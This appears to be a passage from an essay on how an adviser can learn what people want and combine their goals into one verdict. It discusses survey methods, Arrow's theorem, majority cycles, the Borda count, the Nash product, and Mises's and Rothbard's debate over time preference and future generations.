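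Anonymous questions help, and so does asking people what they think others want. The think tank Populace does both in a survey of Americans' hopes for their country. Respondents choose between bundles of aims, which makes it harder to give the respectable answer every time, and then say what they expect most people to choose. A large gap between people's own choices and the choices they expect from others suggests that they have misjudged one another, perhaps because people keep quiet about their views in public.

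Honest answers can mislead as well. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, wishes that people have fitted to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman who grew up where girls do not go to school may say sincerely that she does not want an education. An adviser who applies the majority standard and takes her answer at face value will approve of keeping her out of school, even though she gave that answer because she has so few prospects. Yet people also give up unreachable goals for good reasons, and an adviser can accept a retired footballer's word that he now prefers chess. It helps to ask whether the person would still turn the option down if it became available and they knew what it was like.

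The survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues offers some evidence that hardship does not generally make people want less. For many of the central aspects, people who rated their situation lower valued improving it more. Older respondents, for example, valued an extra point of physical health more than younger ones did. But someone who has got used to bad health may rate it as decent, and then neither the rating nor the choice shows that anything is missing.

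### Deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time to study an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of people, then give them balanced briefing material and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts from different sides. At the end they ask the original survey questions again. This gives participants a better chance to object, ask for missing facts and notice conflicts between their goals than a few sentences in a survey experiment would.

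Organised deliberation is the closest practical method to learning people's informed preferences, but it has weaknesses. The organisers choose the briefing material, and the German rent-control experiment shows how much that can matter. Confident speakers may influence a group for reasons unrelated to the facts. People who change their opinion may have corrected a belief about means or come to want something different, so the organisers need to measure beliefs and goals separately, before and after the deliberation. The millions who did not take part still hold their old opinions, so an adviser who follows the deliberators is acting on what most people would probably want if they had deliberated too, and should say so.

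Informed preference can also be abused. Baron warns that people who impose their religious or other ideals on others often claim that the goals they frustrate are not the others' true goals. Helen may be as sure about avocados as her friend is. The safest use of informed preference is therefore to give people the information and let them answer again. Working out for them what they would say is much riskier.

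### Signs that something has gone wrong

The clearest warning that a survey may not have found out what people want is that their answers change with the wording when the facts stay the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The programme with a certain outcome was chosen by 72 per cent when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22 per cent when the description said that 400 would die. A majority that exists under only one of two equivalent descriptions is a poor guide to anyone's goals. Researchers can check for this effect by giving each version to a random half of the sample.

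People can sensibly answer differently when a question is worded differently. They may, for example, call food very important and still not want any more of it. Benjamin and colleagues compared the values they had estimated from choices with answers to three direct questions. The correlation was 0.84 when the question was how important an aspect was, 0.87 when it was how valuable a little more of it would be, and 0.93 when it was how much the respondent would give up for it. The survey also checked whether respondents were paying attention. In about 2 per cent of the choices, one aspect got better and the other got worse, so anyone who kept picking the worse option was probably not reading.

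A change in survey method can look like a change in values. The blog *What's wrong?* discusses surveys in which fewer Americans called patriotism, religion or having children very important to them in 2023 than in 1998 or 2019, while more said so about money. The pollster Patrick Ruffini pointed out that the earlier surveys were done by telephone and the last one online. People may be keener to sound patriotic and less keen to sound greedy when they are speaking to an interviewer. Americans' values may have changed as well, but the comparison cannot show how much.

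A supposed goal is also suspect if the respondent stops wanting it when he imagines getting its benefits in some other way. Suppose a tenant says he wants rent control. The interviewer can ask whether he would still want it if his own rent would stay low without it. If he says no, rent control was a means, and the interviewer can then ask what he would do with the money. If he says yes, he may be thinking of other tenants, or he may want landlords to earn less even if no tenant gains from it.

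## Combining many people's goals into one verdict

### What speaks for counting heads

Once an adviser knows what each person wants, the many wishes still have to become one verdict. The majority standard gets there by counting heads, and for a choice between two options this is hard to beat. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. In plain words, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them as follows:

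1. The rule produces a result for every possible combination of votes.
2. It treats all voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap votes.
3. It treats both options alike, so the result reverses if everybody changes sides.
4. It responds to support: if an option is winning or tied and some people switch to it, it wins.

Every other rule breaks at least one of these conditions. Giving a landowner two votes breaks the second. Requiring two thirds of the votes to change a constitution breaks the third, because it favours leaving things as they are. People may want that, just as courts presume defendants innocent. The theorem does not show that anyone ought to accept the conditions. Rothbard complained that nobody defends counting each person for one, and May does not defend it either, but assumes it in the second condition.

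When there are two options, majority rule also disappoints the fewest people, since the losing side is the smaller one. If everybody has the same amount at stake, it creates the most total satisfaction. Someone who is equally likely to favour either option in future votes has the best chance of getting their way under majority rule.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, gave a further argument for majorities, which applies to questions of fact. Suppose each voter has a 60 per cent chance of judging a factual question correctly, independently of the others. The majority in a group of three will then be right 64.8 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. This is a reason to trust majorities about means, such as whether a tariff will raise incomes. The argument does not apply to ultimate ends if, as Mises thought, there is no correct answer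 to find. If each voter is wrong more often than right, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong. And voters who all follow the same few opinion leaders are no more reliable than those leaders.

### Minorities that always lose

Suppose a town has 600 families in a valley and 400 on the hill above it, and it makes ten decisions about where to build something useful. If the families divide differently each time, always 600 to 400, the average family wins six of the ten decisions. If every decision pits the valley against the hill, the valley families win all ten and the hill families win none. In both cases, every decision satisfies 600 families and so meets the majority standard.

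Judging the ten decisions together would not help the people on the hill. The valley families would rather have all ten buildings than six, so a plan to share them fails by 600 to 400. Someone who thinks the hill should get a few buildings has to appeal to a value outside the majority standard.

One such value is that a group should be able to block some options in proportion to its size. The idea goes back to the economist Hervé Moulin, and Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues develop a version of it in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). In their version, a group that makes up a share *s* of the population can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all of them prefer more than 1 − *s* of the available options to it. If the town has ten possible plans, the hill families, with 40 per cent of the population, can block the three they like least, provided they agree on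 which these are and find them all unacceptable. Moulin showed that if groups could block more than their proportional share, every option might be blocked.

The protection depends on having enough options. With only two, the hill families can't block either one, because they can prefer at most half of the options to the one they dislike. Whoever draws up the list can also weaken the veto by adding terrible plans for the minority to waste it on.

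### Three popular goals that cannot all be met

May's theorem covers choices between two options, but people usually have several goals. A country might have three equally large groups of voters and three budget goals: lower taxes (T), keeping present spending (S) and no deficit (B, for balance). The government can meet any two of these goals but not all three, and each group wants a different pair.

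| Group | Lower taxes (T) | Present spending (S) | No deficit (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share in favour | Two thirds | Two thirds | Two thirds |

Each goal has a two-thirds majority, but the government cannot achieve all of them together. Every voter in the example wants something possible. The impossible combination appears only when somebody adds up the answers goal by goal, so a newspaper that polled the goals one at a time might wrongly conclude that voters are childish and want the impossible.

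The same pattern has occurred in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Two believe the contract forbade a certain action, and two believe the defendant did it, but only one judge believes both. If the court votes on each point separately, it will find the defendant liable, but if it votes only on the verdict, it will not.

This is a problem for Mises's argument that most people want life, health and abundance. Even if a majority wants each of these, there may be no particular mixture of them that a majority supports. When goals compete, the adviser has to ask people about mixtures of goals rather than about each goal separately.

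### Letting people rank the packages

There are three possible packages in the budget example: TS (lower taxes and present spending, with a deficit), SB and TB. Suppose the groups rank them like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TS | SB | TB |
| 2 | SB | TB | TS |
| 3 | TB | TS | SB |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer TS to SB, groups 1 and 2 prefer SB to TB, and groups 2 and 3 prefer TB to TS. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever package the government picks, two thirds of the voters would rather have one of the others.

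If parliament votes on two packages first and then puts the winner against the third, whoever decides the order also decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS against SB | TS | TS against TB | TB |
| SB against TB | SB | SB against TS | TS |
| TB against TS | TB | TB against SB | SB |

If people vote for the package they prefer in each round, the package that enters last always wins. But they may vote strategically. In the first row, group 1 can foresee that if TS wins the first vote, it will then lose to TB, the package group 1 likes least. Group 1 does better by voting for SB in the first vote, although it prefers TS. SB then wins that vote and goes on to beat TB. The order of the votes still decides the result, but the person who sets it has to choose a different order to get the package they want.

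An adviser who only judges policies has the same power without holding any votes. A treasury that favours TS can truthfully report that most people prefer it to SB, and say nothing about TB.

In theory, the trouble gets worse when a decision involves several issues at once. One package can then beat all others only if people's wishes balance around it in a very special way. A cycle among three packages can also spread to the entire range of possibilities, so a clever chair could lead a committee to almost any result through a series of majority votes.

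### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better way of combining rankings would avoid the problem. His answer, published in 1951, assumes a finite group of at least two people and at least three options. Each person ranks the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. A rule then uses everyone's rankings to determine, for each pair of options, which one is collectively better or whether they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states the modern form of the result, which is that no rule can meet all five of the following conditions.

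| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings. |
| Social ordering | The collective result is itself a ranking. It compares every pair, and if *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. |
| Weak Pareto | If everybody strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is collectively better than *y*. |
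| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective comparison of *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*, whatever they think of other options. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else prefers. |

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which it breaks whenever there is a cycle.

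The budget example gives some idea of why the conditions clash. Under independence, the ranking of any two packages can't depend on how people rank the third. In each pair, two groups prefer one package and one group prefers the other, so a rule that treats all groups and packages alike must decide the three pairs in the same way. Following the two groups each time produces a cycle, and following the one group produces the reverse cycle. The rule can avoid a cycle only by declaring all three pairs tied. Arrow's proof is more general because, instead of equal treatment, it requires only that nobody be a dictator.

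The political scientist William Riker concluded that "the will of the people" is incoherent. Most people who work on the subject now use Arrow's theorem to see what each decision method gives up, and hardly anyone proposes giving up non-dictatorship.

Relaxing social ordering doesn't achieve much. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if "better than" must still be consistent but "equally good" need not be, the other conditions leave only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some group gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can prevent the opposite of what he or she wants. If the group includes everybody, each citizen has a veto, with the drawbacks of the unanimity principle. Allowing gaps in the rankings has a similar result. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, found that if rankings are unrestricted and may be incomplete, a set of conditions that closely resembles Arrow's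 and includes equal treatment of people leaves only a unanimity rule.

Even the Pareto condition, which looks the safest of the five, can give a bad result when unanimous agreement rests on a mistake. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. They cannot both be right, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. This is a reason to apply the condition to people's ends or informed preferences rather than to the measures they favour. Dropping the condition altogether would allow rules that ignore everyone's wishes. In practice, people who want a usable method relax unrestricted domain or independence, or collect more information than rankings contain.

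### How often cycles occur in real votes

Cycles would become more common as the numbers of voters and options grew if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but real voters' rankings are much less random. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, looked for cycles in surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. They turned each respondent's ratings of the parties or candidates, given on an eleven-point scale, into a ranking and compared the options in pairs. In each of the 212 parliamentary elections, one party beat all the others in these comparisons. In the 41 presidential elections, they found one cycle, in Peru in 2011, and it disappeared when they corrected for groups under-represented in the survey.

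Records of actual ranked ballots give nearly the same picture. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, report how many elections had no candidate who beat every other:

| Votes | Number | Without an overall pairwise winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice elections in the United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | About 26% |

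The online polls are the exception, but many of them were small. Those with an overall winner averaged only 33 ballots, for nine options. Ties are common with so few voters, and a tie for first place also leaves a poll without an overall winner, so the 26 per cent figure overstates the share of polls with true cycles.

True cycles do happen. In a three-candidate race for a school board seat in Oakland, California, in 2022, voters preferred Mike Hutchinson to Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick to Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo to Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson got the seat. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports another cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters whom they wanted as prime minister.

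So in elections, an adviser can usually find an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, though that option may not have won. In Alaska's special congressional election of 2022, Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head-to-head, but the counting method eliminated him first because he had the fewest first-choice votes.

Cycles may be more common among packages of goals than among parties. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that they found so few because voters see parties in terms of one or a few political conflicts, such as left against right. People who compare budgets, or towns to live in, may care about many unrelated things. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a varied collection of real rankings, including sports results. In that collection, 86 per cent of the cases had a clear pairwise winner, but only 37 per cent of the rankings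 of cities did.

### Options on a line and the voter in the middle

Cycles cannot occur if the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose five people decide on a tax rate, and their favourite rates are 10, 20, 25, 40 and 60 per cent. The rate of 25 per cent beats anything higher, because three people want 25 or less, and anything lower, because three people want 25 or more. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the favourite of the middle or "median" voter always beats every other option.

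The median is also hard to manipulate. The person who wants 60 per cent gains nothing by demanding 90, because the median is still 25. But for the same reason, the result doesn't change if that person comes to need higher taxes desperately.

This remedy requires single-peaked preferences, so it must be possible to arrange the options on a line where nobody ranks the middle one of any three last. In the budget example, each package comes last for one group, so no such arrangement exists. Even when the options have an obvious order, preferences may not be single-peaked. For example, some citizens may want their country either to fight a war with full force or to stay out of it, and consider a half-hearted campaign the worst choice.

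Discussion may help people agree on what a decision is mainly about, even if they still disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that results from deliberative polls fit this idea, but that more evidence is needed. When two or more issues remain important, there is generally no median voter to settle the matter.

### Giving points for ranks

The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses more of each person's ranking. With three options, a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1, and the option with the most points wins. In the budget example, all three packages get 6 points. The tie avoids the cycle and seems to describe the situation fairly, but the government can't use it to choose a package.

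The count always gives a consistent ranking, but it does so by violating independence. For example, suppose three councillors rank four plans, A to D, with 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. One ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first councillor then moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins with 10, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

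If the first councillor really thinks B is the worst plan, the new result may be reasonable. Two of the three still prefer B to A, but for them A is a close second. The Borda count lets a minority's strong objection outweigh a majority's mild preference, which majority rule cannot do. But ranks are a poor measure of strength of preference, because the gap between A and B depends on how many of the other listed plans a councillor ranks between them.

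The first councillor may also be lying to help A. When critics pointed this out, Borda reportedly answered that his method was meant for honest people. Other methods have this weakness too. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a result about rules that always pick a single winner, where at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under any such rule, either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. An adviser who surveys people for their rankings has the same problem once respondents realise that their answers affect policy.

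### How strongly people want things

Suppose one person slightly prefers a new bus stop on the left side of the street, and another uses a wheelchair and can only reach the left side. They cast the same vote, so any rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish between them.

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey worked out that, when people have unequal stakes in a choice between two options, total satisfaction is greatest if each person's vote is proportional to their stake. Suppose a decision would give each of the 600 valley families 1 unit of satisfaction and take 3 units from each of the 400 hill families. It would pass an ordinary vote by 600 to 400 but fail a weighted vote by 1,200 to 600. Weighting votes by stake could therefore protect a permanent minority from large losses, but a minority that loses a little each time would go on losing.

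Arrow left intensity out on purpose. He accepted that some preferences might be stronger than others, but he saw no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to make up for another's. The economist Amartya Sen later proved that this was the obstacle. Arrow's impossibility remains even if we can measure the strength of each person's preferences exactly on a separate scale, but it disappears once we can compare strength between people. The survey method of Benjamin and colleagues doesn't allow that comparison. It can show how a woman weighs her own wishes against one another, but not whether she values health more than her neighbour does.

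In a less demanding approach, people grade the options as, say, good, acceptable or bad, and each option receives its median grade. Arrow spoke favourably of sorting options into such classes in a 2012 interview. Grading can satisfy versions of all his conditions, but "good" then has to mean roughly the same to everyone, and some people grade more strictly than others.

### Adding and multiplying

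Now suppose an adviser does have numbers for how much each group in the budget example would benefit. These numbers match the rankings above, so majority voting still produces a cycle.

| Package | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS | 10 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 90 |
| SB | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 210 |
| TB | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 60 |

The intensities break the cycle, but the verdict depends on how the adviser combines them. Adding them up (Σ*u*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is the benefit to group *i*) favours TS, which is excellent for two groups and nearly worthless to group 2. Multiplying them (Π*u*ᵢ) favours SB, which gives everyone something decent. This product is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it to describe fair bargains. A low benefit to any group reduces the product sharply. Raising a benefit from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising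 it from 9 to 10 increases the product by only a ninth. A third method ranks options only by the benefit to whichever group does worst. It also picks SB here, and in general it favours equality even more strongly than the product does.

Unlike the product, the sum depends on the units in which each group reports its benefits. Suppose group 2 had used units one tenth the size, reporting benefits of 10, 70 and 30 instead of 1, 7 and 3. The sum would now favour SB, by 81 to 29 over TS. Every package's product would be ten times larger, leaving the order unchanged. The adviser can therefore use the product without knowing whether one group's unit equals another's, which makes it attractive to anyone who shares Mises's doubts about such comparisons.

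It does require a starting point from which to measure the benefits. If group 2 counted from a level 10 points lower, its numbers would be 11, 17 and 13. The order of the sums would stay the same, but the product would now favour TS, by 990 to 510. In a bargain, the natural starting point is what each side gets if the talks fail. The choice is less obvious for a public budget, and a starting point that reflects present privileges will protect them, much as the unanimity principle does.

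### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's own judgments fit the sum or the product. They asked American adults to imagine that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lower the cost of a visit or lengthen lives. Participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals reduced the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

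| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Earlier philosophers had mostly argued from a few cases they had invented. Moore and colleagues used a computer to generate scenarios and selected 18 in which one proposal had the largest sum and another had the largest product. Each scenario had four versions, about waiting times, journeys, costs and years of life. Three people answered each version in each of four conditions, giving 216 answers per condition. Participants saw the numbers alone, with either of two kinds of chart, or with both. The proposal with the largest sum had the largest area in one chart, and the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume in the other.

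Among participants who saw only numbers, 116 of the 216 answers (54 per cent) matched the product and 37 (17 per cent) matched the sum. Random guessing would match each a third of the time. With charts, between 67 and 76 per cent of answers matched the product, and at most 18 per cent matched the sum. The product also did better than a rule that looks only at the worst-off group, and better than versions of the sum that subtract points for inequality.

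The result without charts is less secure than it looks. When the sum and the product agreed, only 42 per cent of answers without charts picked the proposal that both favoured, compared with 64 to 76 per cent with charts, so many participants may have found the numbers confusing. The wording of the question may also have influenced the answers, because a "compromise" suggests that everybody should get something. People might have favoured the sum more often if they had been asked which proposal was best for the community. Participants also did not have to multiply anything, and Moore and colleagues do not claim that they did.

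For many decisions, the choice between the two methods makes no difference. The sum and the product led to different verdicts in fewer than one in a hundred of the possible scenarios when the benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101, and in about one in six when the benefits could be any whole number from 1 to 101.

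## When most people prefer gains now to larger gains later

In the examples so far, everyone received a policy's benefits at about the same time. Many policies bring gains early and larger losses later. Suppose a town of 100 households has saved money to maintain its harbour. It could instead use the money to pay each household a $1,000 subsidy. The harbour would then silt up, and in ten years each household would lose $1,500. Sixty households know all this and still want the subsidy. They aren't mistaken about how to get what they want, so under the majority standard, the town should pay the subsidy and let the harbour silt up.

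### Rothbard's objection from time preference

Rothbard bases his objection on Mises's own economics. Mises taught that people want a given satisfaction sooner rather than later, which economists call time preference. He illustrates this with an apple in an essay in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader*. People value an apple they can eat now more than one they will get next year, and next year's apple more than one they will get in five years.

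Economists describe how impatient people are with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a future benefit or loss is multiplied for each year of delay. If a household's factor is *δ*, a loss of $1,500 in ten years weighs as much as a loss of 1,500 × *δ*¹⁰ dollars today. A household with a factor of 0.97 values that loss at about $1,106 and would rather keep the harbour, while one with a factor of 0.94 values it at about $808 and takes the subsidy. The dividing line is close to 0.96.

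Rothbard points out that if ultimate values are beyond scientific criticism, as Mises held, impatience must be too. An economist who accepts this can tell the households what will happen to the harbour, but not that 0.94 is too low. In Mises Daily, Rothbard imagines a voter who grants that high taxes and subsidies will reduce the country's capital, and that price controls may lead to shortages, but supports these policies anyway because the money or the cheap goods arrive sooner. Unlike the socialist who welcomes a shortage, this voter dislikes the later effects but gives them little weight.

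Mises's doctrine that people's "rightly understood" interests agree is not an adequate answer to this voter. If the phrase means the interests people recognise once they know a policy's consequences, the sixty households already know them and still disagree with the other forty. Mises used the phrase for long-run interests, and Rothbard asks why understanding something rightly should mean caring about the long run. Knowing when a loss will come does not determine how much to mind it. An adviser who sides with the forty because they take the longer view is overriding the majority's values.

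In *Liberalism*, first published in 1927 and later issued in an edition by the Mises Institute, Mises compares the liberal economist to a doctor who advises a patient against tasty food that will damage his health. Nobody accuses the doctor of cruelty, and the patient's sacrifice is only "provisional" because the benefits that follow outweigh it. The comparison makes Mises's position look more natural than it is, because the benefits outweigh the sacrifice only for a patient who cares enough about his later health. Most patients do, and they show it by going to the doctor. But a patient who has heard the warning and prefers ten years of good dinners to twenty of plain ones has not misunderstood anything, so the doctor needs a different argument.

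### Mises's replies

Mises could answer that voters who choose a small gain now would face a large loss later, not a small one, because interventions accumulate. For example, if a cap on milk prices drives out some farmers, the government may try to bring them back by capping the price of cattle feed. That causes a feed shortage, which prompts further controls, and so on through the economy. Mises thought that a country on this path must eventually return to the free market or end in full socialism, which he believed would bring chaos and poverty. Voters would then be choosing economic ruin, which hardly anyone wants.

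Rothbard agrees that many interventions accumulate, price controls above all, but says that others do not. He also says that accumulation can take so long that an impatient majority may knowingly ignore its eventual result. For example, with a yearly discount factor of 0.96, a loss fifty years away counts 13 per cent as much as the same loss today, so a voter who foresees the loss would still take a $1,000 subsidy now unless the loss exceeded about $7,700. With a factor of 0.9, the loss would have to exceed about $194,000.

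The other reply concerns what Mises called the reserve fund, the wealth of the rich that had paid for egalitarian policies. He thought Europe had nearly used it up, so ordinary people would have to pay for any further measures through higher taxes. He assumed they would stop supporting such measures once they saw this. Rothbard answers that an empty fund is no reason to oppose the measures it has already paid for, or to repeal them. He adds that people might not change their minds, since they have often supported such measures knowing that their own incomes would fall, and he expects them to continue.

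European voters kept large welfare states for decades after Mises wrote this in 1949, and paid for them with taxes on ordinary wages and purchases. That counts against his prediction, but it doesn't show that these voters were impatient. Many may have thought pensions and hospitals were worth the money in the long run too.

Mises came close to Rothbard's conclusion when he discussed socialism. If the only objection to it were that it makes nearly everyone poorer, he wrote, economics could not give a final judgment, and people would have to choose according to their values. He avoided this result by arguing that socialism cannot work at all, because it has no way of calculating costs. If interventions accumulate, a similar argument applies to milder policies, because the choice is then between a working economy and none rather than between more and less wealth. But when a policy causes only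 a limited loss of wealth, as with the harbour, Mises's own reasoning leaves the decision to the voters.

### Can impatience be a mistake?

An adviser can still ask whether the impatient voters' preferences stay consistent over time. Suppose a man values anything delayed at 0.6 of its full value, however long the delay. Offered $1,000 today or $1,500 in a year, he compares 1,000 with 900 and takes the money today. Offered $1,000 in ten years or $1,500 in eleven, he compares 600 with 900 and prefers to wait. But when the tenth year arrives, the $1,000 is immediate and he changes his mind. This extra weight on the present is called present bias. His plan is time-inconsistent, meaning he no longer thinks it best when the time comes to carry it out.

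The adviser can criticise this man without appealing to outside values, because before the tenth year he wants to wait, and during that year he doesn't. The criticism doesn't apply to someone with a constant discount factor of 0.94, whose ranking of the two payments stays the same as they come closer. So Rothbard's objection still holds for voters who are steadily impatient, but an adviser can appeal to present-biased voters' own goals.

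Many people seem to be divided in this way. The economists James Choi, David Laibson, Brigitte Madrian and Andrew Metrick surveyed employees of an American company about their retirement savings. Out of every hundred, 68 said they were saving too little and 24 planned to save more within the next two months, but only three did so in the months that followed. An adviser who looked only at what these employees did would conclude that they were content to save little. Some of the 68 may only have been trying to sound responsible, but this is less likely for the 24 who had set themselves a date.

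Some people also choose to limit their own choices. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered customers an account from which they could not withdraw money until they reached a date or total they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, so customers who did not fear temptation had no reason to want it. About 28 per cent of those who received the offer accepted. After a year, savings had grown considerably more among the customers who got the offer than in a comparison group. Most customers turned the offer down, though, perhaps because they trusted themselves or might need the money in an emergency. The experiment shows that some people regard their own impatience as a problem, but not that everyone does.

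Later regret is weak evidence that a choice was a mistake. In ten years all sixty households may wish they had kept the harbour, including those that were steadily impatient, because by then the $1,500 loss will be immediate and they will have spent the $1,000 long before. Similarly, a woman of seventy who wishes she had saved more at thirty has already enjoyed the holidays she would have had to give up. Her regret reflects what she wants at seventy, so it does not prove that she was wrong at thirty.

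### Caring equally about every part of one's life

Some philosophers think that steady impatience is a mistake too. According to temporal neutrality, a person should give equal weight to all parts of their life, so the date of a good or bad experience doesn't matter in itself. Henry Sidgwick defended this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), and John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a rational person has the same concern for every period of life. Neither denied that a person can have good reasons to prefer an earlier benefit. They may die before a later one arrives, or be too ill to enjoy it, or be richer by then and need it less. But a further discount for the date alone seems arbitrary, since a toothache next year will hurt as much when it comes as one would today.

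This is a serious argument, but Mises can't use it. If wanting poverty is no less rational than wanting wealth, wanting wealth sooner is hardly irrational either. An adviser who appeals to temporal neutrality to correct the sixty households is adding a standard of rationality that they may not accept.

Derek Parfit challenged the argument itself. Rothbard cites his article *Personal Identity* (1971) in a footnote. Parfit thought that psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, tie a person to their later self. These connections weaken over the years. A man of twenty may have little in common with himself at seventy, so Parfit thought he could reasonably care less about his older self. Sidgwick had already seen the difficulty. He wrote that if it makes sense to ask why I should give something up for another person, it also makes sense to ask why I should give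 it up for my future self.

Parfit's argument only partly justifies the impatience of Rothbard's voter. It supports discounting for weaker connections to one's later self, but not for time itself. On this view, someone whose character and plans hardly change between forty and fifty has little reason to neglect that decade. As the connections weaken, the later self becomes more like another person, and the voter's impatience becomes more like harming someone else. Parfit drew this conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about a boy who starts smoking with little concern for the illness it may cause him later. If we can no longer call the boy irrational, we can still say that he is acting wrongly, as he would be if he risked making another person ill.

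### When other people pay later

If the harbour will last for eighty years without maintenance, most of the people who lose $1,500 will never have received the $1,000. A voter who wants the subsidy in this case may be patient about his own life but care less about strangers. Time preference explains why people want their own satisfactions early, but not why a stranger's loss should matter less because the stranger lives later. Mises complained that his opponents provide for the present "at the expense of the future", which could refer to losses that the same people bear later or to losses that fall on later generations.

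The case for neutrality is stronger here. Sidgwick thought that, viewed impartially, the value of people's happiness cannot depend on when they live. Rawls argued that the living should not exploit their position in time, and that each generation should save as much as it would want earlier generations to have saved. Parfit's point about weakening connections gives little support to the opposing view, since people also lack such psychological connections to their contemporaries, and few would conclude that they may take their neighbours' money.

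Under the majority standard, the result depends on who is counted. The subsidy passes by 60 to 40 if only the present households count, but fails by 140 to 60 if a hundred later households also count and would all oppose it. Nobody can poll the later households, but we can safely assume they would rather not lose $1,500. Deciding how many future people to include is much harder. Over enough centuries they would outnumber the living in almost every decision, and the adviser would have to defend any cut-off.

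Living people can at least say how far ahead they want decision-makers to plan. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked Americans how many future generations people should consider in collective decisions, counting 25 years as one generation. They reported separately on a minority who already showed unusually strong concern for the distant future. The other respondents named about nine generations on average. In a second sample, which was asked the same question about governments, the corresponding average was about eight.

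If a majority sincerely wants the government to look two centuries ahead, selling out the harbour works against one of that majority's stated goals. But the figures are weak evidence that a majority sincerely wants this. The question opened with a statement that the obligation to protect the world for future generations is a universal value that most people share. The answers also varied so widely that a few very large numbers must have raised the averages, so the typical respondent probably named fewer generations than the averages suggest. And respondents could name any number without giving anything up.

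### A vote that preserved a shared resource

In several experiments, restraint has cost people money. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes one in which five people shared a pool of 100 units. Each unit was worth a little real money, and each person could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow. A group gained nothing from its own restraint, so purely selfish people would have taken everything.

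When each person decided alone, 68 per cent took no more than 10 units, a fair share of what the pool could sustain. Yet most pools collapsed. Of the 18 due to pass to a second group, only four survived the first, and none lasted to a fourth. In another version, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools then lasted until chance ended the game.

The vote made such a difference partly because it required only a majority to be restrained. Suppose each of the five people has a 68 per cent chance of being restrained, independently of the others, and that one greedy person takes enough to ruin the pool. Without a vote, all five have to be restrained, which happens about 15 per cent of the time. With a median vote, three are enough, which happens about 81 per cent of the time. The vote also raised the share who proposed 10 or fewer to 88 per cent, and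 at that rate the chance of a restrained majority is nearly 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that many people are willing to hold back as long as others do, and that a binding vote assures them that they will not be the only ones.

Many pools collapsed when the vote bound only three members and left the other two free to take what they liked. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 84 per cent of pools were still full after 15 groups when the vote bound all five members, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound three. Even when it bound everyone, the vote became less reliable as members had to give up more. Each time the researchers lowered the safe limit by 10 units, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points.

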